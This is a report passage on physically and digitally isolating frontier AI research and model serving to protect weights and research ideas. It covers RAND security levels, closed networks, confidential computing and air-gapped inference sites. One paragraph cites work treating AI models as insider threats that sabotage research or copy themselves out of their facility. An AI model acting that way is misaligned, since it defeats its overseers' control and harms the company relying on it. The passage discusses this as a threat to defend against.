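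*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five security levels to research ideas and identifies 44 ways to attack them. According to the paper, protecting these ideas can affect remote work, travel and communication, and some measures may require government support and years of preparation. The paper leaves each company to decide which ideas justify these measures.

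The main objection is that isolation would slow research. AI researchers constantly try out new code, read papers on the day they appear and talk to colleagues elsewhere. On the SL5 Network they would work in windowless rooms without phones or wireless devices, and outside material would reach them only after screening. If this reduced their output by a quarter, a year's progress would take 16 months. Nobody has measured the real effect, but in a close race a company could lose its lead after even a much smaller delay. Some researchers would probably leave for competitors with easier working conditions, which would make vetted staff scarcer still.

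One option is to apply the strictest rules only to the systems that hold weights, which is the purpose of the two layers in *SL5 Standard*. Researchers could test unreviewed code in confined environments on the outer network, and only work that needed direct access to protected weights would go through the enclave's slower process. Research should be considerably faster this way than inside one large enclave. But the outer network is also cut off from the internet, so researchers would still have to work in secure rooms.

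A company could relax the rules further by keeping its ordinary research on a normal corporate network and isolating only the enclaves. This would avoid most of the delay, but the company's methods would lose the protection of isolation. The compromise would be sensible only for a company that cared more about protecting its weights than its methods.

Automated AI research could strengthen the case for isolation. Thiergart and colleagues write mainly for a company that has almost fully automated its AI research. Such a company would need fewer human researchers inside the isolated facility and would get more value from using its model internally than from serving customers, so isolation would be less of a burden and theft would do more harm. However, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says automated research will likely arrive before SL5 unless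 the current course changes.

The models themselves could also be insider threats. Guo and Tomlinson make this point about AI agents, and Thiergart and colleagues include models that sabotage research or copy themselves out among the threats. Many of the same barriers would help against such models, but Thiergart and colleagues' first draft has no measures specifically for misaligned AI.

NNSA's scientists have done research inside a closed network for decades, so isolated research is possible. However, they are not competing with several other companies to release a product, and most of what they know about nuclear weapons would be illegal to publish anyway. Their example therefore does not show that an AI company could work this way without falling behind. Isolation becomes more realistic if AI agents do most of the work, or if governments impose similar rules on all the leading companies.

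### Isolating service to users

El Capitan is no precedent for serving the public, because all its users are on the classified network. A popular chatbot would also exceed RAND's limit of 50 gigabytes a month. The service in the earlier example, which produced a trillion tokens a day, would send out 2,400 times that amount.

RAND therefore proposed a different kind of protection for models that serve users, based on devices similar to hardware security modules. Banks and internet security companies keep their most important cryptographic keys in these tamper-resistant modules, which can use a key without revealing it. The AI devices would hold the weights, accept questions and return only answers. In 2024 RAND knew of no device of this kind, and a large model would need many of them working together at high speed.

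Confidential computing is a less complete version of the same idea. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected part of a processor, which runs only approved code. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs have published a paper on using this for inference. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step. It could protect weights at ordinary sites from a dishonest administrator, but gaps in current chips leave it weaker against someone with physical access.

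RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about small, specialized sites. It describes SL5 facilities that only run trained models, with one-way data links between strictly separated parts of the system and mathematical proofs that the most important components work as designed. According to RAND, operators could build such facilities today with proven technology. This is consistent with its earlier judgement that SL5 was out of reach, because these sites would have fixed software and wouldn't need to support training or research.

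The same restrictions make such a site unsuitable for most customers. RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access narrow its uses, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Isolated service already exists for government users who can reach a closed network, as OpenAI's model on Venado shows. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) also argues for air-gapped AI systems, citing concerns about the security and privacy of data sent to cloud services.

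A company that serves the general public has to keep a connection open, though it can protect the weights with special hardware, keep logs and limit what each customer can extract. It could still reserve its most capable model for an isolated site and sell access to a weaker one, if it was willing to give up the income from the better model.
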